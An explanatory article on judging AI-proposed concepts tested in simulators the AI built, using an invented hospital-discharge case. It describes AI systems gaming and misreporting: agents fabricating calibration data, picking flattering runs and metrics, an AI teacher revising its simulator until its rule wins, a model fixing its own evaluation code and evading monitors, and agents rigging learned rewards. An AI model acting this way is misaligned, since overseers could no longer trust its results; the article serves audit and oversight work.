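# Testing an AI-taught concept in a simulator that the AI built or shaped

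## Why an AI-taught concept might be tested in a simulator

An AI teacher is an AI system that proposes a concept to people and tries to get them to understand and use it. A concept is a way of grouping or measuring things that should improve predictions or decisions. For example, measuring blood pressure let doctors identify patients who looked healthy but were at risk of a stroke. An AI system that has gone through more records, or played more games, than any person could may form concepts that nobody has a word for. People then have to find out whether those concepts improve predictions or decisions.

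An AI-taught concept can be tested in a simulator, a program or learned model that computes what would happen under given conditions and actions. Engineers have relied on simulators for decades, but the results are harder to interpret when the AI teacher also wrote the simulator, tuned it, or picked the cases it runs. A good result may then show only that the concept is consistent with the AI's own assumptions.

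A simulator can test a concept only through a prediction or a policy (a rule for what to do) derived from it. The simulator computes what happens under that policy and under present practice. A scoring rule reduces the two simulated outcomes to a number, and a person who reads it becomes slightly more or less confident in the concept. That last step is a large inference, because the number describes one policy in one simulator under one scoring rule, and a policy can do well even if the idea behind it is wrong. For example, doctors who prescribed rest to settle the humours sometimes helped their patients, even though humours don't exist.

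Engineers use verification and validation to decide whether to trust a simulator. Verification means checking that the simulator correctly computes the model its makers intended. Validation means checking that the model matches the part of the world it represents closely enough for the intended use. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers makes a similar distinction in *An Emerging Regulatory Framework for Medical Device Simulation*, where validation concerns how well the results match physical tests. A hospital simulator might compute its model correctly and still send patients home at four in the morning, which no real ward does. The US Department of Defense's *Key Concepts of VV&A* (2001), a guide to verification, validation and accreditation, bases a simulation's credibility on its fitness for the intended use. For example, a simulator good enough for planning next month's nursing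 rota may be no help in deciding which patients to send home.

### When no other test is at hand

People use simulation when the direct test is too slow or too dangerous, when the event happens only once, or when nobody can observe the thing in question. It may take thirty years to find out whether new flood defences work. No ethics board would let a company try an unproven insulin controller on patients just to see whether it harms them. A spacecraft has only one chance to land. Hospital records don't show how ready a patient really was to go home.

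Diabetes research offers a precedent. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) granted an investigational device exemption, which is permission to try an unapproved device on people in a study, based solely on results from UVA/Padua, a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes. CompBioMed, a European centre for computational medicine, cites the decision in its seminar slides. The exemption allowed a human study to begin, so testing on people was still to come. The practice has since become common enough to need rules, and in November 2023 the FDA issued final guidance on judging the credibility of simulations that manufacturers submit as evidence for medical devices.

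The stated purpose of NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) is to reduce the risks of decisions that simulations influence. The standard goes back to a 2004 report and to the findings of the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. NASA's companion handbook (2026) treats verification and empirical validation as separate tasks and now includes guidance on AI models.

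### Chess, where people wrote the rules

Chess is the easy case for an AI teacher because its rules are exact and people settled them long ago. A program that applies them correctly implements chess itself, not an approximation of it, so there is nothing left to validate.

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind that learned the game by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human player. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked inside it for concepts that people lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a vector *v* in the network's internal activations. To find one, they take the line of play that AlphaZero's search prefers from some position, and another line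 that the search rates worse. With *z⁺ₜ* and *z⁻ₜ* for the network's activations at step *t* of the better and the worse line, they solve:

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v*·*z⁺ₜ* ≥ *v*·*z⁻ₜ* at every step *t*

In words, the concept has to be at least as present in the good line as in the bad one all the way along, and the vector has to be as sparse as possible, so that it carries little else. (For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality runs the other way.)

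This procedure finds many vectors, most of which are useless for teaching. Schut and colleagues therefore took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the finished program's moves in the relevant positions. They trained it on examples of each concept and checked whether it then did better on examples it had not seen. This test eliminated 97.6% of the vectors. A second filter removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games explained them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

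Each grandmaster then solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In total, the grandmasters scored 13 of 52 before the lesson and 24 of 51 after. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and acknowledge that the lesson may have partly primed the players to look for stranger moves in general. That is hard to rule out because the grandmasters, unlike the student networks, had no comparison course made of random positions from AlphaZero's games.

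For anyone who wants to borrow the method, it matters more that AlphaZero decided which answers were correct. A puzzle counted as solved when the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move, and the student networks were scored the same way. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, to provoke a pawn move that weakens Black's king and later makes a queen sacrifice work. Bishop to e3 counts as a miss, whether or not White could have won with it. Rising scores therefore show growing agreement with AlphaZero, which is a weaker result than growing success at chess.

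AlphaZero's preferences are decent evidence about which moves are good, because it won games under rules it did not shape. A sceptic can also check them by playing out AlphaZero's preferred move and an alternative, with another strong engine on both sides, and counting the wins.

### Where somebody has to write the rules

Hospitals, epidemics and supply chains have no rulebook, so a description of how they work has to be written before they can be simulated, and language models increasingly write it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes two approaches. In a system such as WebDreamer, the language model is itself the simulator and predicts what each action would lead to. In WorldCoder, the language model writes a Python program for how the world changes, and the program then runs without it. Another survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), describes the code-writing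 approach as increasingly prominent. This approach is appealing because people can read the code and get the same result when they rerun it. One system in that survey compiles the written rules of games into playable programs, which readers can check against the rules. They can't check a simulated hospital ward this way because it has no equivalent text.

Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2025), in *G-Sim*, automate nearly the whole job. Their simulators take the form

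*xₜ₊₁* = *F*(*xₜ*, *uₜ*; *λ*, *ω*)

where *xₜ* is the state of the system at time *t* and *uₜ* is whatever people do to it. The structure *λ* fixes which parts exist and which of them drive which others. The numbers *ω* are arrival rates, thresholds and the like. G-Sim builds the two in a loop:

1. A language model reads a description of the system and proposes a structure, as code.
2. A numerical search adjusts the numbers until simulated runs resemble the recorded data. It can look for a single best fit by trial and selection (evolutionary strategies), or estimate a whole range of plausible values (simulation-based inference).
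3. The system compares the result with data it had held back and with known limits, such as the number of beds, and writes up the errors in plain words. Intensive-care occupancy might come out too high at weekends, for instance. The language model reads this and proposes a better structure.

The loop stops when the error is small enough or the allotted rounds run out.

One test used a hospital with three diseases and a limited number of intensive-care and ordinary beds. Holt and colleagues measured the gap between simulated and true outcomes with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one set of outcomes would have to shift to match the other. G-Sim with simulation-based inference had a distance of 5.24. Methods that learned from the data without a proposed structure had distances of at least about 199, so the language model's contribution looks large. But G-Sim with evolutionary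 search had a distance of 101, which suggests that accuracy also depends a good deal on how the simulator's parameters are fitted.

They then used the simulator to choose a policy, a mix of extra beds and a start date for a 20-day lockdown. G-Sim picked 2,500 beds and day 15, while the true optimum was 2,500 beds and day 10. Holt and colleagues call the two policies nearly identical, at costs of 32,703 and 29,274. That seems generous. By their cost formula, beds and lockdown account for 25,400 in both plans. The rest is overflow, the count of patients beyond bed capacity, which is 7,303 for G-Sim's plan and 3,874 for the optimum. Either G-Sim's plan leaves nearly twice as many patients without a bed, or the generated simulator miscounts them.

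For these comparisons, the researchers designed another simulator by hand and used it to produce both the data and the right answers. The results showed that G-Sim can recover a program from a description of it and a sample of its output, which is impressive but not yet evidence about a real hospital. Holt and colleagues also point out that the range of uncertainty from simulation-based inference covers the numbers within a given structure, but not the chance that the structure itself is wrong. This is a serious gap for an AI-taught concept, because a new concept usually enters through the structure. If the language model adds a hidden cause, its strength will be fitted to the data, and the fitted value can look plausible whether or not the cause exists.

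Factory planners can already hand much of this work to AI agents. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026), AI agents built models of production lines in about two minutes each, and one agent working alone rebuilt a robotised welding workshop from a published study. In 2025, a panel of experts had estimated that AI would need one to two decades to be able to build such a model and run the experiments. Some of the models ran smoothly but produced wrong results. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira have the agent build the model, verify it and experiment with it, while the human modeller validates it against the real system.

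### The ward case

In the ward case, an invented example, a hospital gives an AI system its admission and discharge records, and the AI returns a concept it calls "rushed discharge". The AI teaches that when a ward is more than 90% full, some patients go home in a hidden state that makes them more likely to need readmission. No blood test or questionnaire detects the state. The AI advises the staff to delay those discharges until occupancy falls.

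The idea is plausible, since a doctor who needs the bed may well skip a last check or a talk with the family. The advice is also risky, because holding a patient takes up a bed on a full ward while somebody in the emergency department waits for it. The hospital's managers would rather not find out on real patients whether the benefit is worth that risk.

So the AI supplies a simulator it wrote, in which patients arrive, recover, go home and sometimes return. The managers run it once with current practice and once with the holding rule, and the simulated ward does better with the rule.

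In the chess study, AlphaZero marked the answers but did not set the rules of the game. Here the AI teacher proposed the hidden state, wrote the program in which patients have it, and recommended the rule that scores well in that program. Nobody has observed a rushed discharge outside the program. The managers half understand the concept and have a policy with a good score that they could start on Monday, but it is unclear what that score shows about the patients on their ward.

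## Tracing how the AI influenced the simulator

The hospital's managers can begin by listing every choice in the simulator and recording who made it, when, and what that person or system had already seen. This provenance record is meant to show whether the trial of the holding rule was a circular test, meaning one whose outcome depends on the proposer's beliefs or choices in a way that bypasses the facts. A circular test can still give the right answer, since the AI's beliefs may be true, but it adds nothing to what the managers knew after hearing the AI's opinion.

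### The choices to list

The equations deserve the most attention. In the ward program, one line makes a patient in the hidden state more likely to be readmitted. This is an embedded assumption, meaning a line of code, parameter or scenario that already contains the claim under test. Because of that line, any rule that keeps patients out of the hidden state will reduce simulated readmissions.

An AI can also influence a simulator by leaving something out, which is harder to notice. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) had coding agents (AI systems that write and run code) extend an open-source simulator of how tritium, a radioactive fuel for fusion plants, moves through reactor materials. When one agent translated a published model into code, it left out a term for the tritium that escapes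 as radiation damage heals, because the original paper was ambiguous. As a result, the simulated material trapped too much tritium. Human review and extensive testing found the omission, which automated checks alone had missed.

An AI can also introduce errors into the calibration data, the records used to set the simulator's numbers. In the same project, an agent was asked to read measurements off a published graph. It skipped some points, made up others and expressed no doubt about the result, so the team redid the work by hand. Checking the simulator against the agent's readings would have meant comparing one AI product with another.

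A parameter can decide a result without looking like a claim. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) compares an AI judge's verdicts, based on an agent's transcript, with the number of simulated customers who respond to the agent's web page. The customers follow a weighted formula over four features of the page, such as the length of its text. The researchers chose the formula, so a sceptic can object that their choice guaranteed the judge would fail. They answer that plausible changes often fail to help on real web pages also. But they concede that the size of the effect depends on their weights, and they plan to repeat the measurement across a range of weights.

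AI systems that do research from idea to finished paper provide evidence of how an AI might influence the choice of scenarios and outcome measures. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, gave two such systems 20 datasets to choose from. The systems tended to pick datasets on which earlier methods had scored well, or the first few on the list. They sometimes replaced the performance measure the user had asked for. Both occasionally invented data or used only part of what they had, without mentioning it in the paper. Similarly, an AI building a ward simulator could simulate only the busiest weeks, or count readmissions but not hours of waiting in the emergency department.

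The finished program may not show the stopping rule, the bug fixes or the choice of runs to report. G-Sim, the automatic simulator-builder described earlier, stops at limits that people can set in advance. An AI teacher that revises its simulator until its own concept wins is following a different stopping rule, even if nobody wrote it down. Bug fixes can bias the simulator even if each one is correct. If the AI looks for bugs only after bad scores, the bugs that remain will mostly favour its concept.

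### Influence without AI-written code

Sometimes the AI is itself the simulator. It may be a learned world model, meaning a network trained to predict what happens next, or a language model that plays the people in the simulation. The AI's influence then can't be traced to particular lines of code, and every prediction reflects the model's assumptions about the world.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models playing customers with 451 real people in a test of AI customer service agents. The simulated customers created an "easy mode" that inflated the agents' success rates, and they gave uniformly positive feedback where real people were sometimes dissatisfied. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept the agent the same and changed only the model playing the customer. Swapping one version of Anthropic's Sonnet model for another changed the agent's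 success rate by nearly nine percentage points. Nurses and patients differ from online shoppers, but a simulated ward sister who always has time to apply the holding rule would similarly make the rule look better than it is.

The AI may also have taught the engineers who then wrote the code. An engineer who has sat through lessons on rushed discharges will be inclined to include them in the simulated ward, and the version history will list a human as the author of every line. The strength of this effect is hard to guess. Bhave and colleagues observed that agents working from a published description tend to reproduce its mistakes along with its merits, and a person working from an AI's description could easily do the same. The record should therefore note when each engineer first heard of the concept. Better still, before the lesson, the engineers could write down how they think the ward works.

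### The routes as a diagram

In a causal diagram, each arrow means "affects". The route that makes a simulator useful as a test runs:

whether rushed discharge is real → what happens to patients → hospital records → numbers in the simulator → score

The harmful routes start from the AI teacher:

- AI teacher → equations, parameters, choice of data and scenarios → score
- AI teacher → outcome measure → score
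- AI teacher → simulated behaviour of staff and patients → score
- AI teacher → engineers' ideas about the ward → equations → score
- AI teacher → stopping, bug fixes and choice of runs → reported score

After the teacher, none of these paths depends on whether the concept is true. Its truth does affect the score through the teacher, because the AI formed the concept from the hospital's records. That is a reason to give the AI's opinion some weight, but the simulator only reproduces that opinion.

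Two thought experiments help to tell the routes apart. In the first, the AI holds the opposite belief but the real ward is unchanged. If the score would have changed, at least one harmful route affected it. In the second, rushed discharge doesn't exist but the AI's belief is unchanged. If the score would have stayed the same, the useful route didn't affect it.

### Riggable and influenceable processes

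*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal version of this problem for agents that learn their goal while acting on it. The agent's actions and observations make up its history *h*. A learning process *ρ* gives each possible reward function *R* (a rule that scores the agent's results) a probability *P*(*R* | *h*, *ρ*).

The process is riggable if the agent can change, by its choice of policy, the reward function that it will end up with on average. The process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on the environment *μ*, so that the agent's actions can reveal it but not alter it. Formally, there has to be some *η*, a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment, such that for every history:

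*P*(*R* | *h*, *ρ*) = Σ *P*(*R* | *η*, *μ*) × *P*(*μ* | *h*, *ξ*), summed over all environments *μ*

Here *ξ* stands for the prior probabilities of the environments. If no such *η* exists, the process is influenceable.

In their example, a child asks one parent for career advice and takes it. Becoming a banker brings a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor a reward of 1. The mother is certain to answer "banker" and the father "doctor", so the child can pick the career by picking the parent, which makes the process riggable. If asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, whichever career follows, an agent that maximises its reward still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. But asking her is the worse choice when judged by either reward function alone.

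If the parents always agree, asking either of them reveals a fact that was already fixed, so the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent's answer is a separate coin toss, the average result is the same whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because the child's choice of parent determines the answer whenever the two disagree.

Armstrong and colleagues use chess to show that this remaining influence can do harm. A coin toss determines whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it may swap the rewards so that it earns the point if its side loses. Whether or not it swaps, it has a one-half chance of being rewarded for a white win, which makes the process unriggable. But the agent will swap, since losing on purpose is easier than winning.

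The definitions carry over to simulators if we replace the reward function with "the concept passed" and the child's question with the AI's modelling choices. A test is riggable if those choices shift the chance of a pass. It is uninfluenceable if they can only help reveal a result that conditions in the real ward already determine. The chess case is a reason not to judge a simulator by its overall pass rate, because it could pass the right share of concepts and still pass the wrong ones.

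An agent can also influence a learning process by avoiding information. In a small grid world, Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent in a setting where both parents would have said "doctor" if asked. The agent learned to ask neither of them and went for the banker's money. This plan was worth 4.9 by the agent's own measure and −0.1 by the correct one. A provenance record should therefore include the checks that nobody ran.

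Armstrong and colleagues suggest putting the standard beyond the agent's influence. An agent told to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't change what was written. If it is told to maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own. The hospital could likewise settle its outcome measure, scenarios and pass mark before the AI proposes a rule, but people would have to get a lot right in advance. Simulators usually need modifying, and Armstrong and colleagues think that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

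### Mistake, selection and intent

An AI can bias the test unintentionally by putting the same mistaken belief into both the concept and the simulator. The mistake would appear in the earliest version of the code and stay there regardless of the scores. The lesson, code comments and tests would all be consistent with it, particularly if the same model wrote them. One sign of such a mistake is an assumption given without evidence. *Simthesizer* (2026), a framework in which agents build simulators of the computer systems that run language models, offers a format for exposing these gaps. Its validation report separates decisions based on evidence from unresolved assumptions.

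Selection happens when the AI, or the people using it, try many versions and keep whatever passes. No step has to be dishonest. Evidence of selection can be found in the project's history, such as abandoned versions, unreported runs, and changes made soon after bad scores. Luo and colleagues found that both research systems they studied chose which experiments to report by a method that had access to the test results. The systems favoured runs with strong test scores even when training or validation results were weak. Neither system trained on the test data, and there was no evidence that they deliberately picked flattering measures.

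Most of this doesn't show in the finished product. Luo and colleagues had a language model audit the systems' work for such flaws. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) adds that the usual safeguard, announcing the analysis in advance, is weak here because a researcher can run the model privately first. An AI teacher can likewise run its own simulator privately before announcing a test.

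*Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes how to measure selection directly by replaying the agent, together with its analysis, on random parts of the data. This gives an estimate of how much more often the agent chooses an analysis when the result looks favourable. The hospital could give the AI random halves of its records and have it build a new simulator from each. If the AI lowered the definition of a full ward from 90% to 85% whenever 90% gave a poor score, that would be strong evidence of selection.

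Intent would mean that the AI made choices so that its concept would pass the test. Possible traces are edits whose stated reasons don't match their effects, gaps in the logs, and different behaviour when the AI expects a review. A capable AI with this intent would try to leave none of these, so a clean record is weaker evidence against intent than against selection.

The intent can also come from a person. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told coding agents to choose, from defensible analyses, the result that best fitted a hypothesis. In 5 of 20 runs, one agent used a rule that declared the hypothesis supported if either of two estimates was significant. Without the instruction, it used that rule in 1 of 20 runs. The numbers are small, but the rule let the agent favour the hypothesis without having to relax the threshold for significance. The record should therefore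 include the prompts as well as the code.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and its own evaluations

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Opus 4.6 discloses a real case of influence through bug fixes. In section 1.2.4.4, "On evaluation integrity under time pressure", Anthropic reports that it used the model extensively to "debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyze results, and fix issues under time pressure". It acknowledges that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could influence the infrastructure that measures its capabilities in this way.

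Anthropic does not think the risk was significant for Opus 4.6. It argues that its current training practices are unlikely to produce models with dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and says it found no evidence of such goals in this model. It also warns that, as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It says it is monitoring the problem and developing mitigations.

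This reply addresses only intent. A model with harmless goals can still misread a test, or fix the bugs that lowered its scores before the bugs that raised them. Some of the evidence for harmless goals may also come from evaluations that the model helped to repair, and the section doesn't list those evaluations. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic reports that the model had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors, which makes a lack of evidence somewhat less reassuring.

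The problem affects some results in the card more than others. Anthropic ran the evaluations in-house except where it names an outside tester. For instance, the ARC Prize Foundation scored the model on reasoning puzzles from the foundation's own private set. Readers worried about the model's influence can give such results more weight.

### AlphaEvolve and the fast verifier

In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025), Google researchers Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta gave an AI system a much larger role in their checking procedure, then removed its influence from the final result. They used AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the best ones. One of their problems, MAX-4-CUT, is to divide the points of a network into four groups so that as many links as possible run between different groups. They wanted to prove that even a close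 approximation to the best division is hard to compute. For this they needed a "gadget", a small network that fits into an existing style of proof.

The time needed to score a gadget grows exponentially with its size, so the researchers had AlphaEvolve speed up the verifier, the program that does the scoring. The resulting verifier was about 10,000 times faster for the final gadget. Their main worry was that AlphaEvolve would produce a verifier that was fast but wrong, so they tested candidates on synthetic problems and had a separate language model judge whether the code was correct. Either check alone let wrong verifiers through, but judging by human inspection, the two together were enough. The original slow method could not supply the right answers for the largest test problems, so the team took them from faster verifiers that AlphaEvolve had produced earlier.

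Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025) confirm in *AI as a research partner*, their post about the work, that they rechecked the final gadgets with the original brute-force algorithm, which goes through every case. The theorems therefore do not depend on the fast verifiers; relying on those alone would have been worryingly circular. A faulty verifier could have led the search past a better gadget, but it could not have made a false theorem look true. With the 19-point gadget, MAX-4-CUT is now known to be hard to approximate within a factor of 0.987, down from 0.9883.

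The recheck was possible because a slow program can apply the exact mathematical definition of a valid gadget. A hospital has no equivalent program for checking whether rushed discharge exists.

### The record for the ward case

Bhave and colleagues propose rules for keeping such a record. Each code change includes a note on how much of it came from AI and a link to the reason for the change, and the full log of the AI session goes into the same archive. They recommend enforcing the essential rules with automatic scripts, because agents overlooked written instructions during long sessions. AI-written summaries can't replace the logs, because they left out or obscured some of the agents' decisions.

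*An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) has agents register the candidate models they try and their modelling decisions, while the software around them withholds some of the data for testing. The withholding works even if an agent is careless, but the register is complete only if the agent records everything. A hospital should likewise keep its software's logs separate from the AI's reports.

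In the ward case, the hospital's analyst fills in the record from saved versions of the program, session logs and conversations with staff. The analyst finds that the AI wrote six versions before handing one over.

| Choice | Who made it, and when | What they had seen | What the analyst notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | AI, version 1 | Hospital records | The hidden state raises readmission risk, and a longer stay removes it. Both are embedded assumptions |
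| Parameters | AI, version 1; changed in version 4 | Scores of versions 1 to 3 | The extra risk went up after the holding rule had lost three times |
| Calibration data | Hospital supplied two years of records; AI dropped transfers between wards | All the records | Nobody at the hospital approved the omission |
| Scenarios | AI, version 2 | Score of version 1 | Winter weeks only, when the ward is fullest |
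| Outcome measured | AI proposed it; managers agreed | Managers had heard the AI's lesson | Counts readmissions, leaves out waits in the emergency department |
| Stopping rule | Nobody wrote one down | Not applicable | The AI stopped at version 6, the first in which the holding rule won |
| Bug fixes | AI, versions 3 and 5 | Scores of earlier versions | Both fixes look correct, and both helped the rule |
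| Runs reported | AI handed over version 6; managers ran it twice | Managers had not seen versions 1 to 5 | The losing runs survive only in the logs |
| Simulated people | AI, version 1 | Hospital records | Fixed formulas; no language model plays staff or patients |
| Human review | A hospital engineer, after version 6 | Had heard the AI's lesson | May share the AI's assumptions |
| Checks not run | Nobody | Not applicable | No run without the hidden state |

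The timing of the changes points to selection. The equations could also contain a mistaken belief, since only the AI's own reading of the records supports the hidden state. Intent isn't needed to explain the record, but it can't be ruled out. The managers can now ask why the rule lost in the first five versions, and whether the extra risk was changed in version 4 for any reason other than the score.

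## What a passing result shows when the AI shaped the test

The managers now know that the AI influenced almost every choice in the ward simulator. The holding rule's win can still be informative, even if the test is biased. How informative it is depends mainly on how often the simulator would let a false concept pass.

The argument against the win goes like this:

1. The AI built the simulator on the belief that rushed discharge is real.
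2. The holding rule wins because of the parts of the program that express this belief.
3. So the rule would probably have won even if rushed discharge did not exist.
4. A result that is about equally likely whether a claim is true or false gives little reason to believe the claim.
5. So the win gives the managers little reason to believe in rushed discharge.

The hospital's records shaped the AI's idea, so the win has some basis in fact. But the managers already gave the AI's opinion some weight when they heard the lesson. If they now treat the win as further evidence, they count that opinion twice, because the winning program is based on it.

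### How far a pass should move belief

Bayes' rule puts a number on "little reason". If *C* means that the concept is true, then:

*P*(*C* | pass) = *P*(pass | *C*) × *P*(*C*) / [*P*(pass | *C*) × *P*(*C*) + *P*(pass | not *C*) × *P*(not *C*)]

Suppose the managers have heard the AI's case and put the chance that the concept is true at 0.2. They could run an independent test, which 90% of true concepts and 10% of false ones pass. Or they could use the AI's own simulator, which might pass 95% of true concepts and 80% of false ones. These figures are invented, but they show how the rule works. Out of 1,000 such concepts, 200 would be true and 800 false:

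| Test | True concepts that pass | False concepts that pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 180 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Shaped by the AI teacher | 190 of 200 | 640 of 800 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

The AI's simulator passes slightly more of the true concepts than the independent test does, but it also passes most of the false ones, so a pass gives very little evidence that a concept is true. The strength of that evidence depends on the ratio of the pass rate for true concepts to that for false ones, which is 9 for the independent test and about 1.2 for the AI's simulator.

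A failure in the AI's simulator still counts against the concept. Only 10 true concepts fail there, compared with 160 false ones, so a failure cuts belief from 0.2 to 0.06. In the ward case, the holding rule lost in each of the first five versions. If the AI had handed over version 1, the managers would have had a fairly strong reason to drop the idea. The later win doesn't cancel that loss. If the AI was always going to revise the program until the rule won, a win was certain whether or not the concept was true, and the ratio for the win is exactly 1. However, version 1 also had bugs, and true concepts may fail in a buggy program more than 5% of the time, which would make the loss weaker evidence than the table suggests.

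Running the final version again adds almost no evidence either, because a program that won once through a built-in assumption will win again for the same reason. Someone who treated ten wins as independent evidence would mistakenly raise the ratio to the tenth power and arrive at a belief of 0.58.

How much a pass raises belief depends heavily on the 80% pass rate for false concepts. If only half of them passed, a pass would raise belief to 0.32. No one seems to have measured this rate directly for AI-written simulators, and the nearest evidence comes from AI systems that test their own code. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs that five language models had written. They placed each program in a conversation as the model's own answer, then asked the same model for tests. These tests caught about 14% of the faults,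 compared with 25% when the model saw only the task description in a fresh conversation. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the effect of seeing the code.

Tests written after the code missed 86% of the faulty programs, and even tests written by models that couldn't see the code missed 75%. The models were mostly small, and the researchers deliberately kept faults that were hard to find, so neither figure shows how often such tests miss ordinary bugs. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found a similar pattern. When models saw buggy code, only about 3% of the tests they wrote failed on that code and passed on the corrected version.

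An AI can also favour itself through the questions it sets. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had language models write translation tests and grade the answers. Each model ranked itself first, against the consensus of the other models. Both the choice of texts and the grading contributed to this bias, and the combination was worse than either alone. An AI teacher that picks the scenarios and the outcome measure could bias the result in the same two ways.

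The hospital could estimate its AI's false-pass rate by testing decoys, which are concepts the managers have good reason to think are false. Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) did something similar in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*. They invented a statistical method that they had no reason to expect would improve predictions, and showed how easily questionable choices in a simulation study could make it look better than well-established rivals. The managers could ask the AI to build simulators for ten decoys, such as a hidden state in patients who go home on even-numbered dates. If eight pass, the estimated false-pass rate is about 80%. A capable AI might recognise the decoys and treat them differently, so the managers should choose more plausible ones than this example.

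### Taking the assumption out

In the version that the AI handed over, one line sets the chance of readmission. It is 30% for patients who go home from a ward that is more than 90% full and 10% for everyone else. Each week, 100 patients go home from a ward that full, and 30 of them come back. Under the holding rule, the same 100 patients wait until occupancy falls, and only 10 come back. The program therefore credits the rule with this saving:

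100 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 20 readmissions a week

If the managers set both rates to 10% and run the program again, the saving is zero. The simulator also contains arrivals, beds and lengths of stay, but all 20 saved readmissions come from that one line.

This removal test works for other simulators too:

1. Find the embedded assumption. Write the concept's central claim in one sentence, then look for every line, parameter or scenario that would have to change if the sentence were false.
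2. Remove it. Put in the value that a person would have used before hearing of the concept.
3. Rerun the simulator with the same simulated patients and nothing else changed.
4. Report what survives, next to the original result. In the ward case, that is "20 with the assumption, 0 without it".

Step 3 matters because AI systems often change several things at once. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, points out that an agent that changes the method, the dataset and a setting together has only observed a difference, but hasn't tested its hypothesis. The survey also warns that releasing code and results, which is now routine, doesn't show that the experiment could have counted against the hypothesis. Publishing the ward program would let anybody reproduce the 20, but the result would be just as circular.

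The managers need to choose the replacement value carefully. Suppose another 200 patients a week go home from less crowded wards. The original program then has 50 readmissions a week (30 from full wards and 20 from the rest), while the version with both rates at 10% has only 30. The AI could fairly object that the new version no longer resembles the hospital. The managers can then give all 300 patients the same rate of 16.7%, which restores the 50 readmissions and still produces a saving of zero.

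Sometimes part of the benefit will remain. If 5 of the 20 remained, something else in the program would have to be producing them, perhaps a line that gives held patients an extra check of their medicines. The managers would then have to ask who wrote that line and on what evidence. If the simulator is a trained network, it has no line to delete, but the managers could retrain it without the ward's occupancy as an input and see whether the benefit remains.

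Removing an assumption from a simulator shows whether a result depends on it, but not whether the assumption is justified. Without gravity, the planets in a simulator of the solar system fly off in straight lines, but this dependence isn't a problem because people have measured gravity in many ways that don't involve simulating planets. The only support for the 30%, however, is the AI's reading of the records, and the AI raised the extra risk after its rule had lost three times.

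### The same problem in other fields

Researchers who work on inverse problems call this kind of circularity an "inverse crime". In an inverse problem, they work backwards from measurements to a cause, such as from echoes to the shape of a hidden object. To test a method, they often invent an object, compute the echoes it would give, and check whether the method recovers the object. Wirgin, in *The inverse crime*, credits the term to the mathematicians Colton and Kress, who use it for generating the data and inverting it with the same model. They warn that this makes the recovery trivial, and want the program that generates the data to have "no connection" to the program that inverts it.

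In practice, researchers are a little less strict. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of methods for imaging the body with electric currents, calls the same-model test a natural first step, because a method that fails even this test probably has a bug. It then recommends testing with an independent model, or at least a much finer mesh (the grid dividing the simulated body). *AdjointFlow* (2026) describes a similar precaution. A program learned to reconstruct objects from wave data computed at one level of numerical accuracy, and the researchers then tested it on data computed at lower levels.

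But all of those solvers approximate the same physics, so the check catches only numerical coincidences. A programmer who rewrote the ward simulator in another language and kept the 30% would get the same 20. Using a different model doesn't guarantee a better answer either. In Wirgin's example, a straight-line method inverts data from a curved model. It always returns a single answer, and its error grows with the curvature. With a moderate curve, it might return 0.48 when the true value is 0.40.

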